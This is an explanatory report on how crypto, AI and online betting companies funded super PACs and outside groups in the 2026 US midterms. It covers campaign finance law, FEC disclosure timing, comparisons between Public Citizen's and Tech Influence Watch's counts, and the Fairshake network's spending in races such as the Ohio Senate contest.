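# Corporate Spending on the 2026 US Elections by Crypto, AI and Online Betting Companies

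## How companies may spend money on American elections

Under American law, a company may not give any of its own funds to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. Since 2010, it has been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on independent advertising about candidates, or to give the money to a group that buys the advertising. Companies used this freedom more in the 2026 election cycle, the two years ending on 31 December 2026, than in any previous cycle. In its update of 29 October, the watchdog group Public Citizen put companies' gifts to such groups at $737 million, with more than half coming from cryptocurrency, AI and online betting firms. The groups report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and nearly every figure on the subject is based on those reports.

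### From the ban on gifts to the super PAC

The Federal Election Campaign Act bans companies from giving money to candidates. A company can get around the ban to a limited extent by setting up a political action committee (PAC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), the company may pay the PAC's running costs, but the money for candidates must come from the company's stockholders, its managers and their families. Each may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

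Until 2010 the Act also barred companies from paying for their own election advertising. In January 2008 Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, released a documentary about Hillary Clinton, who was then running in the Democratic presidential primaries, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand. The Act barred corporations from funding a broadcast that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary, so the group feared prosecution and sued. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies may spend as much as they like on independent election advertising. According to the FEC's summary of the opinion, the justices held that such spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", even when a corporation pays. They left in place the ban on company gifts to candidates and upheld the rules that require advertisers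 to report their spending and put their names on their ads.

The argument depends on the spending being independent. An independent expenditure is money that a group spends to urge a vote for or against a named candidate, without consulting the candidate or the party. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court reasoned that a gift to a candidate can buy a favour, but that an ad made without the candidate's involvement is worth less to the campaign and makes a poor bribe. If the group plans the ad with the candidate or the party, the law counts its cost as a gift to the candidate, and the limits on gifts apply.

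*Citizens United* settled what one company could do alone, but not whether donors could pool unlimited sums. SpeechNow.org, a small association, wanted to collect money from individuals and spend all of it on independent ads, but the Act barred any individual from giving such a group more than $5,000 a year. In November 2007 it asked the FEC for an opinion, but the agency had too few commissioners to issue one, and SpeechNow.org then went to court. On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else (FEC, 2010). The court struck down the contribution limit for such groups but left in place the requirement that they register and report their donors.

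SpeechNow's donors were individuals, but later FEC opinions confirmed that committees like it may also take unlimited sums from corporations and labour unions. People soon called these committees super PACs.

### The groups that can take a company's money

A super PAC may accept any amount from a company but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts. It runs one like a super PAC and can contribute to candidates from the other, which accepts only limited amounts from permitted donors. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists a few kinds of donors who may not give to either type of committee, including foreign nationals, national banks and companies with federal contracts.

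The same FEC rule lets super PACs take unlimited money from other political committees, so a parent super PAC can fund affiliates, which are committees that get most of their money from it. Companies in an industry that want support in both parties can fund one parent, which then funds one affiliate for Republican races and another for Democratic ones. Viewers see the affiliate's name on its ads, and may not be able to tell from it which industry paid.

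The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on election money, defines dark money groups in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) as groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. Most are nonprofits. They must report their ads once they spend $10,000 on one election, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, but they can usually keep their donors' names secret. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor but not the people or companies that funded the nonprofit.

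| Type of group | Unlimited company money? | Gifts to candidates? | Names its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run PAC | No, only running costs | Yes, up to $5,000 per election | Yes |
| Super PAC | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hybrid PAC | Yes, in one account | Yes, from the other account | Yes |
| Dark money nonprofit | Yes | No | Usually not |

### What the public can see, and when

Donors and advertisements are disclosed on different schedules. Committees must file periodic reports naming everyone who gave more than $200. In an election year, a PAC can choose to file monthly or quarterly. Monthly reports are due by the 20th of the following month, and quarterly reports by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends. A gift made to a quarterly filer on 1 July 2026 might therefore not be disclosed until 15 October.

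Committees must disclose advertising much faster. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that has spent $10,000 on independent ads in a race must report the spending within 48 hours of the ad appearing. In the last 20 days before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

Because of the gap between these schedules, voters may not learn who gave late in the campaign until after the election. The FEC's *2026 Monthly reports* lists 14 October as the last day covered by the pre-election filings. Committees did not have to name later donors until 3 December, a month after the vote on 3 November. If a company wrote a cheque to a super PAC on 15 October, voters could learn within a day or two which ads the super PAC was running and for whom, but not who had just paid for them.

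### One million dollars in the filings

Suppose a company gives $1 million to a super PAC in September 2026. The super PAC passes the money to its affiliate, which spends all of it on a television ad in October. Both committees file monthly reports, but the company doesn't file any.

| Date | Event | Entry in the filings | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Company gives $1 million to the super PAC | Receipt, super PAC's October report | 20 October |
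| 15 September | Super PAC sends $1 million to the affiliate | Disbursement, super PAC's October report | 20 October |
| 15 September | Affiliate receives the $1 million | Receipt, affiliate's October report | 20 October |
| 5 October | Affiliate's ad goes on air | Affiliate's 48-hour report | 7 October |
| 5 October | The same ad | Affiliate's pre-election report | 22 October |

The same $1 million appears in five entries. Adding up what the two committees raised gives $2 million, as does adding up what they paid out, because each total counts the money once for the parent and again for the affiliate. Anyone who downloads every report of independent expenditures without removing duplicates will also find the ad twice, because the affiliate has to list it again in its next regular filing.

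Calculating company contributions and advertising costs separately helps avoid counting the same money twice. Company contributions are the sum of receipts from companies, excluding transfers between committees. Advertising costs are the sum of independent expenditures, taken from the regular filings and, for days those filings do not yet cover, from the quick reports.

A contribution is money that a group receives, and an expenditure is money that it pays out. The two totals seldom match, even when both are right. A super PAC can also spend on staff and polling, or keep cash for the next cycle. Money that a donor has only promised doesn't appear in any filing. Journalists often blur the terms. Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026), a 30 June article on Public Citizen's count, says companies and groups "have already spent" $517 million. Companies had given that sum to committees,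 some of which still had much of it in the bank.

### Primaries, general elections and safe seats

Most seats in Congress change hands, if they do at all, through two votes. In the primary, usually in spring or summer, each party's voters choose a nominee. In the general election in November, all voters choose between the nominees. (California and Washington instead put every candidate in one primary and send the top two to November, whatever their party.)

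Most districts are safe seats, where one party is so far ahead that the November result is hardly in doubt. The Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates every race for Congress, rates these seats "Solid" or "Likely" for one party, and closer contests "Lean" or "Toss-up". A race is competitive if it is a general election rated "Lean" or "Toss-up", or a primary that was close in the polls. Competitiveness has to be judged before the vote because the spending itself may have caused a wide final margin.

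When a safe seat has a contested primary, the primary decides who goes to Congress. In an imaginary district that votes Democratic three to one, the sitting member retires and five Democrats run. The winner gets 16,000 of the 50,000 votes in the primary, then easily wins a general election in which 250,000 people vote, so those 16,000 primary voters in effect chose the representative. A group with $1 million to spend has $20 for each voter in the primary and $4 for each in the general election. In the primary, it is also trying to persuade people who cannot use party labels to choose between the candidates.

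This is why a super PAC's win rate alone is a poor measure of its effect on elections. A group can back a hundred incumbents in safe seats and see nearly all of them win without changing any result. A group can also see most of its candidates lose and still have put two or three people into Congress who would not otherwise be there.

Disclosure is also weaker in primaries. A super PAC that files monthly has until 20 June to report its May donors, so voters in a 2 June primary cannot look up who paid for the final month's ads before they vote.

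### The ruling of June 2026 on party spending

In the middle of the 2026 campaign the Supreme Court removed another limit, the long-standing cap on how much political parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates. The cap varied with the office and the size of the state. For Senate races it ranged from $127,200 to $3,946,100, The Washington Times (2025) reported, citing figures from the Republican campaign committees. Those committees had sued over the cap in 2022 together with two Republican politicians, including JD Vance, then a Senate candidate.

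On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on coordinated party spending by six votes to three, overruling its 2001 decision upholding them. The concern behind the caps was that a donor could get around the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a large sum to the party, which would then spend it as the candidate wished. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority thought existing rules were enough to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, which it now regards as the only kind of corruption that can justify limits on campaign money. Those rules treat money earmarked for a candidate as a gift to that candidate and require parties to publish their donors.

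The ruling directly changed little for companies. They still may not give treasury money to federal candidates or to a party's federal campaigns, and a super PAC still may not plan its ads with a candidate. Company executives can give up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee in 2025 and 2026, plus additional amounts to certain special accounts. *NRSC v. FEC*, an analysis by Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, predicts that parties will become more attractive to donors but that super PACs and nonprofits will remain popular. That seems right for corporate money in particular, because a company that wants to spend treasury money on federal races must still either buy independent ads itself or pay an outside group to do so.

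### A regulator without a quorum

When the Court ruled, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, could not enforce the remaining limits. The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to act. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, after two Republican members had resigned and President Trump had fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left five months later, so the FEC had only two commissioners, both Democrats, for the whole of the 2026 campaign.

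With only two commissioners, the Federal Election Commission cannot open an investigation, fine anyone or issue an advisory opinion, the kind of ruling that first allowed super PACs to take company money. The law stayed in force. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that the commission can still enforce it after regaining a quorum and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. But civil penalties have a five-year time limit. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that by December 2026 more than 300 cases were waiting and about a third of them were close to that limit.

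The agency's staff kept publishing the filings and flagging missing data and excessive contributions, so the figures for 2026 are public and anyone can add them up. But without a quorum, the agency could not act if a committee misreported its donors or a company illegally gave money under another donor's name. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, enough to restore the quorum, on the evening of 7 December, almost five weeks after the election.

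## What the $517 million, $646 million and $737 million figures count

Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, published its count of company gifts three times during the 2026 campaign. All three counts start on 1 January 2025 but end on different dates, so each total includes the one before it.

Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, counted $517 million through 31 March in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026), which the group released on 30 June. On 27 August, Public Citizen added gifts from April through June, bringing the total to $646 million (*New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*). It raised the total to $737 million on 29 October, five days before the vote, in *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). That last figure may cover gifts only through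 the end of September, as a quarterly update would, and it can't include any made after 14 October, the last day the pre-election filings covered.

| Published | Gifts through | Total from companies | Added since last report | From crypto, AI and Big Tech, and betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 31 March | $517 million | – | $294 million (57%) |
| 27 August | 30 June | $646 million | $129 million | $344 million (53%) |
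| 29 October | 30 September or 14 October | $737 million | $91 million | $391 million (53%) |

The $391 million figure comes from the October press release, which Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reproduced. Public Citizen treats AI and Big Tech as one sector.

In the August report, the group put betting at $76 million and AI and Big Tech at $62 million. Subtracting both from $344 million leaves about $206 million for crypto. In June, the figures were $46 million for betting, $60 million for AI and Big Tech, and $189 million for crypto. Between April and June, then, betting companies gave about $30 million, crypto companies about $17 million, and AI companies about $2 million. These amounts are differences between rounded numbers, and if Claypool moved a donor from one industry to another, that would look like a change in giving.

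That makes about $50 million of the quarter's $129 million, and companies in other industries gave the remaining $79 million. By October, those other companies had given $346 million over the cycle. In 2024, crypto companies gave more than $170 million of the $461.5 million total, so everyone else gave at most about $290 million. Other companies' giving has also grown, by at least $50 million.

None of the three totals includes money from the last weeks of the campaign, because the reports covering those weeks weren't due until 3 December. Committees won't report contributions made after 23 November until the end of January 2027. As of early December, Public Citizen's latest total was still $737 million, and the final total will almost certainly be higher.

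### Company gifts since 2010

Public Citizen's series goes back to 2010, the year of the *Citizens United* decision. Presidential elections usually draw more money than midterms, so the two are best compared separately.

| Midterm cycle | Company gifts | Presidential cycle | Company gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $12.8 million | 2012 | $84.9 million |
| 2014 | $31.9 million | 2016 | $117.9 million |
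| 2018 | $71.7 million | 2020 | $111.4 million |
| 2022 | $184.1 million | 2024 | $461.5 million |
| 2026, as of the October report | $737 million | | |

Before 2026, company gifts grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 from one midterm to the next. The same growth would have brought the 2026 total to between $410 million and $475 million. Companies passed that level before April, and the October total is four times the 2022 figure.

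In *The Corporate Spending Surge* (2026), Robert Weissman, who also works at Public Citizen, suggests that the early figures are so low because most large companies held back from big public gifts, worried about how candidates and customers would react. If he's right, some of the rise may be money that companies used to give through dark money groups and now give openly. That money can't be separated from new money in this series, which only measures disclosed gifts.

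A study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found a similar change among donors of all kinds. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) examined the 40 largest midterm donors since *Citizens United* and found more money, less transparency, and new industries such as crypto surging while labour unions dropped out.

For 2010 to 2024, Claypool used data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign finance records, and for 2026 he used FEC data. OpenSecrets and Claypool may not have classified corporations in exactly the same way. In the June report, the figures in the chart add up to $1.59 billion, but the text gives $1.58 billion. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a 60% rise over 2024.

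### From the filings to a total

Claypool adds up the gifts of $5,000 or more that super PACs and hybrid PACs report receiving from for-profit corporations. The $5,000 threshold hardly affects the totals, since it would take nearly 1,500 uncounted gifts of just under $5,000 each to raise the October total by 1%.

The filings separate individuals and political committees from organisations, but "organisation" covers unions, charities and trade associations as well as companies. Someone has to go through the names by hand to pick out the corporations. Excluding the committees also removes transfers from a parent super PAC to its affiliates.

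Crypto.com appears in the filings as Foris Dax, and DraftKings as DK Crown Holdings. Claypool treats Gemini, a crypto exchange, and Winklevoss Capital Fund as one donor because the same twin brothers founded both.

The totals must also exclude duplicates. When a committee corrects a report, it files a new version that lists the same gifts again. Gifts made in cryptocurrency sometimes appear twice in the FEC's database, according to *Colophon*, the methodology page for Molly White's tracker of crypto and AI money.

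An earlier count by Public Citizen suggests how much a total can change depending on how donors are sorted. The group counted corporate donations to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, for the first half of 2025. The press release reproduced in Insider NJ's *Trump’s MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List* gives a total of $83.5 million, while the version now on Public Citizen's own site gives $73.2 million. Both versions describe the same filing, so presumably someone found duplicates or decided that some donors weren't corporations. The same 12% reduction would bring the October total down to about $650 million, which is still 40% above 2024.

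It can also be hard to tell a company's money from its owner's. Claypool's list of MAGA Inc.'s corporate donors includes EWB Services LLC, a $1.5 million donor that he labels an "Individual / Family Spending Vehicle". He labels two other donors of about $1 million each "Unknown / Private". A much bigger example is the $21.3 million that Winklevoss Capital Fund gave to Digital Freedom Fund, a super PAC set up by the Winklevoss twins. If the twins had given the money personally, the super PAC would have had just as much to spend, but the corporate count would have been $21.3 million lower.

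### Sorting donors by industry

In the June report, ten donors from crypto, AI and betting supplied $262 million, half of everything companies had given. The industry totals therefore depend heavily on how Claypool classified a few donors, two of which fit more than one industry.

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in both crypto and AI. In 2024 it was one of the main donors to Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC. By the end of March 2026 it had given $50 million to Leading the Future, an AI super PAC. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's eyes to verify that they are human and has its own cryptocurrency. It gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., and Claypool labels it "AI / Crypto".

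Claypool appears to have counted both under AI. His $60 million total for that sector included $50.1 million to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc. The $6 million equals Tools for Humanity's $5 million gift plus $1 million from RapidX Labs, a technology company. Moving the $50 million and the $5 million to crypto would cut the AI total to about $5 million and raise crypto's from $189 million to $244 million. The combined total for the three industries would stay at $294 million.

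Claypool's choice seems right for the $50 million, because it went to a super PAC that exists to elect candidates friendly to AI. But it means most of the "AI" money came from an investor rather than a company that builds AI systems.

The firm's total also varies a great deal with who is counting:

- Claypool has it at $51.65 million through March, all from the firm itself.
- Reuters, in *The New Kingmakers* (2026), put the firm's own gifts at more than $81 million in August.
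- White, in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, had it at $93.5 million in June. Her method adds gifts from people who name the firm as their employer.
- *The New York Times*, as Claypool notes, reached $115.5 million in May by adding the founders' campaign donations to the firm's.

Reuters found that at least $23.8 million of the firm's money went to Fairshake during this cycle. Claypool's table in the June report shows no such gift, and he concludes that the firm "has apparently shifted priorities" to AI. Either the money arrived after March or the June count left it out. If it was left out, the $517 million figure was about $24 million too low.

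### Money given and money spent

Reuters's $517 million figure includes money that had not yet been spent and money that went to contests outside Congress. Reuters reported on 20 August that companies had spent the full amount "on the 2026 U.S. House and Senate races", and Claypool uses "spent" in much the same way.

Fairshake began 2026 with $193 million and still had about $130 million in August, according to the same Reuters article. MAGA Inc., which had received 19% of all company gifts by October, can also save unspent money for a later election.

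Donations from DraftKings, FanDuel and their competitors count as federal money because they went to Win for America, a federal super PAC. Reuters found that the companies were directing most of this money through two affiliates to races at the state level, where betting companies face the most regulation. Betting made up $76 million of the $646 million in August, so more than a tenth of the federal total came from an industry that was mainly trying to influence state legislatures.

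The ads these committees buy aren't purely corporate spending either. Companies supplied two-thirds of Leading the Future's money through March, and individuals gave most of the rest. When the committee buys a $3 million ad, no one can tell which donors paid for it.

### What the count leaves out

Claypool says his total is probably too low. It omits three kinds of money, which matter much more for some industries than for others.

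Personal gifts are the largest category left out of the corporate count. A gift from a company's president is excluded even if it was made for the sake of the company's interests. Billionaires had put $433 million into the midterms by July, according to Fortune's *Money usually wins elections* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc. Those two gifts nearly equal the June report's total for the whole AI sector.

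The count also omits dark money and gifts to committees that register only with a state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave at least $40 million to a dark money nonprofit, Reuters reported. Meta put $65 million into state-registered super PACs. Together, these gifts come to at least $105 million, more than the $62 million that Public Citizen attributes to AI and Big Tech through June.

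The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million by late September from AI companies, their executives and their investors, including gifts to dark money groups. That is about three times Public Citizen's figure. The two totals aren't quite comparable, because the Campaign Legal Center's runs later and covers only groups tied to the AI industry, but most of the gap exists because Public Citizen leaves out money from executives and investors. Crypto's biggest donors, such as Coinbase and Ripple, gave large sums directly from company funds, which Public Citizen does count. Comparing the two industries with Public Citizen's figures therefore understates AI's spending.

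### Inflation and the rest of the election

Inflation explains little of the increase from $461.5 million in 2024 to the record $737 million. Prices would have to have risen by 60% in two years to account for all of it. In June, the total was only 12% above 2024, and inflation of about 3% a year would account for half of that increase.

Company gifts are still small compared with all the money in the election. Reuters reported that AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, projected that all spenders would spend $11.6 billion on ads for the midterms. The previous record was $11.2 billion in the 2024 cycle. Companies' $737 million equals about 6% of the projected total, up from about 4% in 2024. These percentages are only a guide to scale, since committees don't spend everything on ads and AdImpact's figure is a forecast.

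Total advertising spending grew by less than 4% over two years, probably less than prices did, so AdImpact's total may not be a record after adjusting for inflation, although corporate spending still would be.

Rich individuals still gave more than companies did. The 20 biggest donors had given $1.2 billion to federal races by late August, according to a *New York Times* analysis reproduced in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). All the companies in Public Citizen's count had given $646 million through June. The two groups overlap because the list of 20 includes some corporations.

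### How Tech Influence Watch counts

White, a technology writer who takes no industry funding, uses the same FEC filings to follow money from donors to committees and then to spending on federal elections. Her site, Tech Influence Watch, covers crypto and AI but not betting.

In October, White reported in *Tech Influence Watch* that crypto and AI donors had given $526.6 million to candidates and committees of all kinds. Committees focused on crypto or AI held $352.2 million, and $182.6 million had gone directly into federal elections, about a third as much as donors had given. White warns readers not to add these figures together.

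Her definition of a donor is also much wider than Claypool's. She includes companies for which crypto or AI is a meaningful part of the business, their senior staff, and people who invest heavily in either industry. If a donor lists a tracked company as an employer, she credits the gift to that company. This is why she listed $37.6 million under OpenAI in June, although the company says it doesn't fund Leading the Future and that staff who give do so personally.

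That month Tech Influence Watch showed $408.1 million from the two industries, while Claypool had $249 million for crypto and AI through March. Some of the difference is money that arrived in the spring, but White's figures also include $85.2 million from Elon Musk and $83.8 million from Jeff Yass, an investor in TikTok, which together could account for all of it. Both men have large interests outside crypto and AI, so it's debatable how much of their giving belongs to either industry. The two counts agree closely on Crypto.com, which gave almost entirely from company funds. Claypool has it at $38.6 million and White at $38.7 million.

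Like Public Citizen's count, White's site doesn't track state campaign finance or dark money, so both leave out Meta's gifts to state super PACs.

Because White follows the spending, she can also sort it by type of race. On election night, *Election results* put crypto and AI super PACs' spending on general elections at $112 million, including $92.4 million in 16 races rated Toss-up or Lean. For safer seats, White separated money that backed the favourite from money that backed the underdog. The super PACs had spent another $133.8 million on the primaries for 88 of the seats. Public Citizen's method can't produce figures like these because it tracks money only until it reaches the committee.

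Even a careful tracker can confuse money available to spend with money already spent. In February, White wrote in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that the crypto industry had "dumped at least $288 million into the 2026 midterms", more than double the $130 million it spent in all of 2024. As the title indicates, much of the $288 million had not yet been spent. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs had spent $170.5 million by the morning of 3 November, 31% more than in 2024. With AI super PACs included, the total was $250 million.

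A separate tally, PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?*, supports her crypto figure. It uses filings through 11 November and shows that the industry's groups spent $168.1 million for and against candidates and gave $70 million to other political committees.

The $170.5 million that crypto committees spent only partly overlaps with the $206 million that crypto companies gave through June. By the end of March, crypto companies had given $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., which White doesn't count as a crypto committee. Crypto committees also paid for some of their ads with money left over from the last cycle. Crypto and AI committees began this cycle with $70.5 million in leftover money, nearly all of which must have been crypto's, since AI companies had barely taken part in 2024.

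## Crypto companies and the Fairshake super PAC

Crypto companies gave about $206 million of the $646 million in Public Citizen's August count, far more than AI or betting companies did. Much of it went to Fairshake, a super PAC founded in late 2023. Its main donors are Coinbase, a large crypto exchange; Ripple, a payments company with close ties to the cryptocurrency XRP; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake was first active in the 2024 election, and the AI industry later set up a similar super PAC.

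### How Fairshake worked in 2024

A few crypto companies pool their money in Fairshake, a super PAC that supports the industry's allies and opposes its critics in both parties. Fairshake passes much of the money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Protect Progress spent almost $1 million before the 2024 Texas primaries, all of it on Julie Johnson, a Democrat who won her race.

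Crypto groups spent $132.9 million on 67 House and Senate seats that year, by White's count. They spent about $10 million on each of two Senate races to help the Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, win.

The ads seldom mention crypto. Most of the television ads and fliers that crypto and AI groups paid for in the March 2026 Illinois primaries contained promises to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, and only a few alluded to either industry (Fortune, 2026). Presumably few people choose a senator based on crypto policy, so ads are more effective when they address subjects that voters already care about.

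The 2024 Ohio Senate race became the model for crypto election spending. The Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had called crypto "speculative products run by reckless companies". According to Tomlin (2026), in *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race*, Defend American Jobs spent $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. That was 30% of all spending by crypto groups in the election. Brown lost, and Fairshake soon took credit, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

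It's far from clear that Fairshake's ads decided the Ohio Senate race. Trump carried the state by 11.2 points on the same day, and a Democrat would have struggled there against any opponent. But the ads can still deter senators from voting against the industry if they believe such ads might decide the next race. Brian Armstrong, the CEO of Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

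Crypto groups continued this pattern in the 2025 special elections. In Florida, they spent $1.67 million supporting Republican Randy Fine, nearly half of all independent spending in his race. He then voted for both of the industry's main bills. In Virginia, they spent $1 million supporting James Walkinshaw in the Democratic primary for the seat of the late Gerry Connolly, who had criticised Trump's crypto ventures. Walkinshaw won the seat.

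### The money behind Fairshake in 2026

Fairshake had $64 million left over from the 2024 election. By early 2026, according to White, it had raised another $129 million, all but about $1 million of it from Coinbase ($56 million), Ripple ($48 million) and Andreessen Horowitz ($24 million).

Together with the leftover cash, that gave the network $193 million at the start of the election year, nearly $60 million more than it had spent in all of 2024. Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) listed the $24 million from Andreessen Horowitz on 30 January, so the gift seems to have arrived in time for Public Citizen's June report. That report left it out, which probably made the $517 million total about $24 million too low.

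By 31 July Fairshake had received $137.4 million over the cycle, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, only about $8 million more than seven months earlier. It had passed $65 million to its affiliates and still had $113 million in the bank. Reuters's figure of about $130 million for August presumably includes the affiliates' own cash. The companies had contributed before most of the primaries, when members of Congress were still deciding how to vote on the industry's bills and could see how much Fairshake had to spend.

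### Digital Freedom Fund and Fellowship PAC

Some crypto executives disliked funding Democrats at all. The Winklevoss twins of the crypto exchange Gemini gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 but nothing in the 2026 cycle. They instead gave $21.3 million to Digital Freedom Fund, which promises to help realize Trump's vision of America as "the crypto capital of the world." Kraken, another exchange, also switched to Digital Freedom Fund, giving it $1 million.

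White found that 92% of the money crypto companies and their executives gave directly to candidates and partisan committees by early 2026 went to Republicans. The companies gave separately to MAGA Inc.

Fellowship PAC announced in September 2025 that it had $100 million in commitments, but its first filing, which ran to the end of that year, showed no receipts and no cash. It later spent money, including $350,000 on a Republican senator in Nebraska, but it seems to have received far less than $100 million. All the crypto committees had about $260 million for the midterms, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake had about $201 million of that by July, including its leftover cash, and the Winklevoss money accounts for another $21 million. That leaves less than $40 million from all other sources, including Fellowship's donors.

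A smaller group, First Principles Digital, has ties to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who is the industry's strongest supporter in the Senate. It promised a "multi-million dollar" campaign for Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, but spent $810,000. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $10 million to help Elissa Slotkin beat Rogers, although he had by then dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin.

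### What the industry wanted from Congress

The industry sought two main bills. Congress passed the first, the GENIUS Act, in 2025. It regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, and gives companies a legal basis for issuing them.

The CLARITY Act matters more to most crypto companies because it would decide who regulates everything else. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, treated many tokens as unregistered securities and took companies to court. Under President Trump, a former adviser to the industry heads the agency, and it has largely stopped doing this. The next president could reverse the policy again. The bill would divide oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving the CFTC the larger part.

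NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the dispute over that division. The CFTC is a far smaller agency, and critics think the industry chose it to escape close scrutiny. Crypto executives deny this and argue that tens of millions of Americans already own these products and that any clear rules would protect them better than none.

The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025. The bill needed 60 votes to come up for debate in the Senate, but on 15 September 2026 it got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

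That vote shows why Fairshake spends money on Democrats. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, the industry needed at least seven Democratic votes to take up its bill. It got none, not even from Slotkin and Gallego, whom it had spent about $20 million helping to elect.

The September vote was procedural, and senators have never voted on the bill itself, so its sponsors could still try again. They had not done so by mid-November, when *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported Lummis's argument that the bill already closes a loophole Democrats had complained about. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and supporters will have to start again in a Senate that Democrats control.

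### $170 million across 100 seats

Crypto groups had spent $170.5 million on races for 100 House and Senate seats by the morning of the election. The Fairshake network spent $154.5 million of that. About $75 million of the network's spending supported Republicans and $30 million supported Democrats. Another $36 million opposed Democrats, and $13.5 million opposed an independent in Nebraska.

White classifies $125.5 million of the $170.5 million as spending on ads meant to help Republicans, and the other $45 million as spending on ads meant to help Democrats.

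| | Supporting the party's candidates | Opposing their rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping Republicans | $83.9 million | $41.6 million | $125.5 million |
| Helping Democrats | $31.1 million | $13.9 million | $45.0 million |

Even the $45 million overstates the industry's support for Democrats, because it includes ads that attacked Democrats in primaries to the benefit of their Democratic rivals. The largest such item was $10.3 million against a Senate candidate in Illinois. No Democrat in a general election got more than about $1 million of help. The three who got that much, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, were sitting House members who had voted for both crypto bills and whose seats Cook rated Solid or Likely. In 2024, Slotkin and Gallego each received ten times as much.

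The groups also spread their money more thinly. They were active in 100 seats, up from 67 in 2024, but median spending per seat fell from $817,000 to $367,000. In 26 seats, they spent about $150,000 each. Such small sums across safe districts are hard to explain as an attempt to change results. The spending looks more like a reward for members who had voted as the groups wanted, or a reminder to those who hadn't yet.

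Crypto money helped the Democrat Shomari Figures win a House seat in Alabama in 2024. In 2026, after his district was redrawn to favour Republicans, crypto groups spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his opponent, but he won.

### Ohio again

When JD Vance became vice president, Ohio's governor appointed Jon Husted, a Republican, to Vance's Senate seat. Husted became a vocal supporter of the CLARITY Act. Sherrod Brown ran in the November 2026 special election for the last two years of Vance's term.

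Press figures for the crypto industry's spending in Ohio range from $40 million to $64 million because they cover different committees and ads.

| Amount | Whose spending | On what | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Defend American Jobs | Support for Moreno | 2024 election |
| $46 million | Defend American Jobs | For Husted and against Brown | 21 October 2026 |
| $52 million | The same, plus $5.9 million from Digital Freedom Fund | For Husted and against Brown | 21 October 2026 |
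| $40 million | All crypto groups | Support for Husted only | 2026 election |
| $64 million | All crypto groups | For Husted and against Brown | 2026 election |

In 2024, one committee spent $40 million supporting Moreno. In 2026, all the groups together spent $40 million praising Husted and another $24 million attacking Brown. The 2026 total of $64 million was the most the industry has ever spent on one race.

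As usual, Fairshake spent through an affiliate, sending just over $24 million to Defend American Jobs in September. That group spent about $24 million in Ohio that month, $18.6 million of it for Husted and $5.7 million against Brown. Crypto groups spent roughly another $12 million between 21 October and the election.

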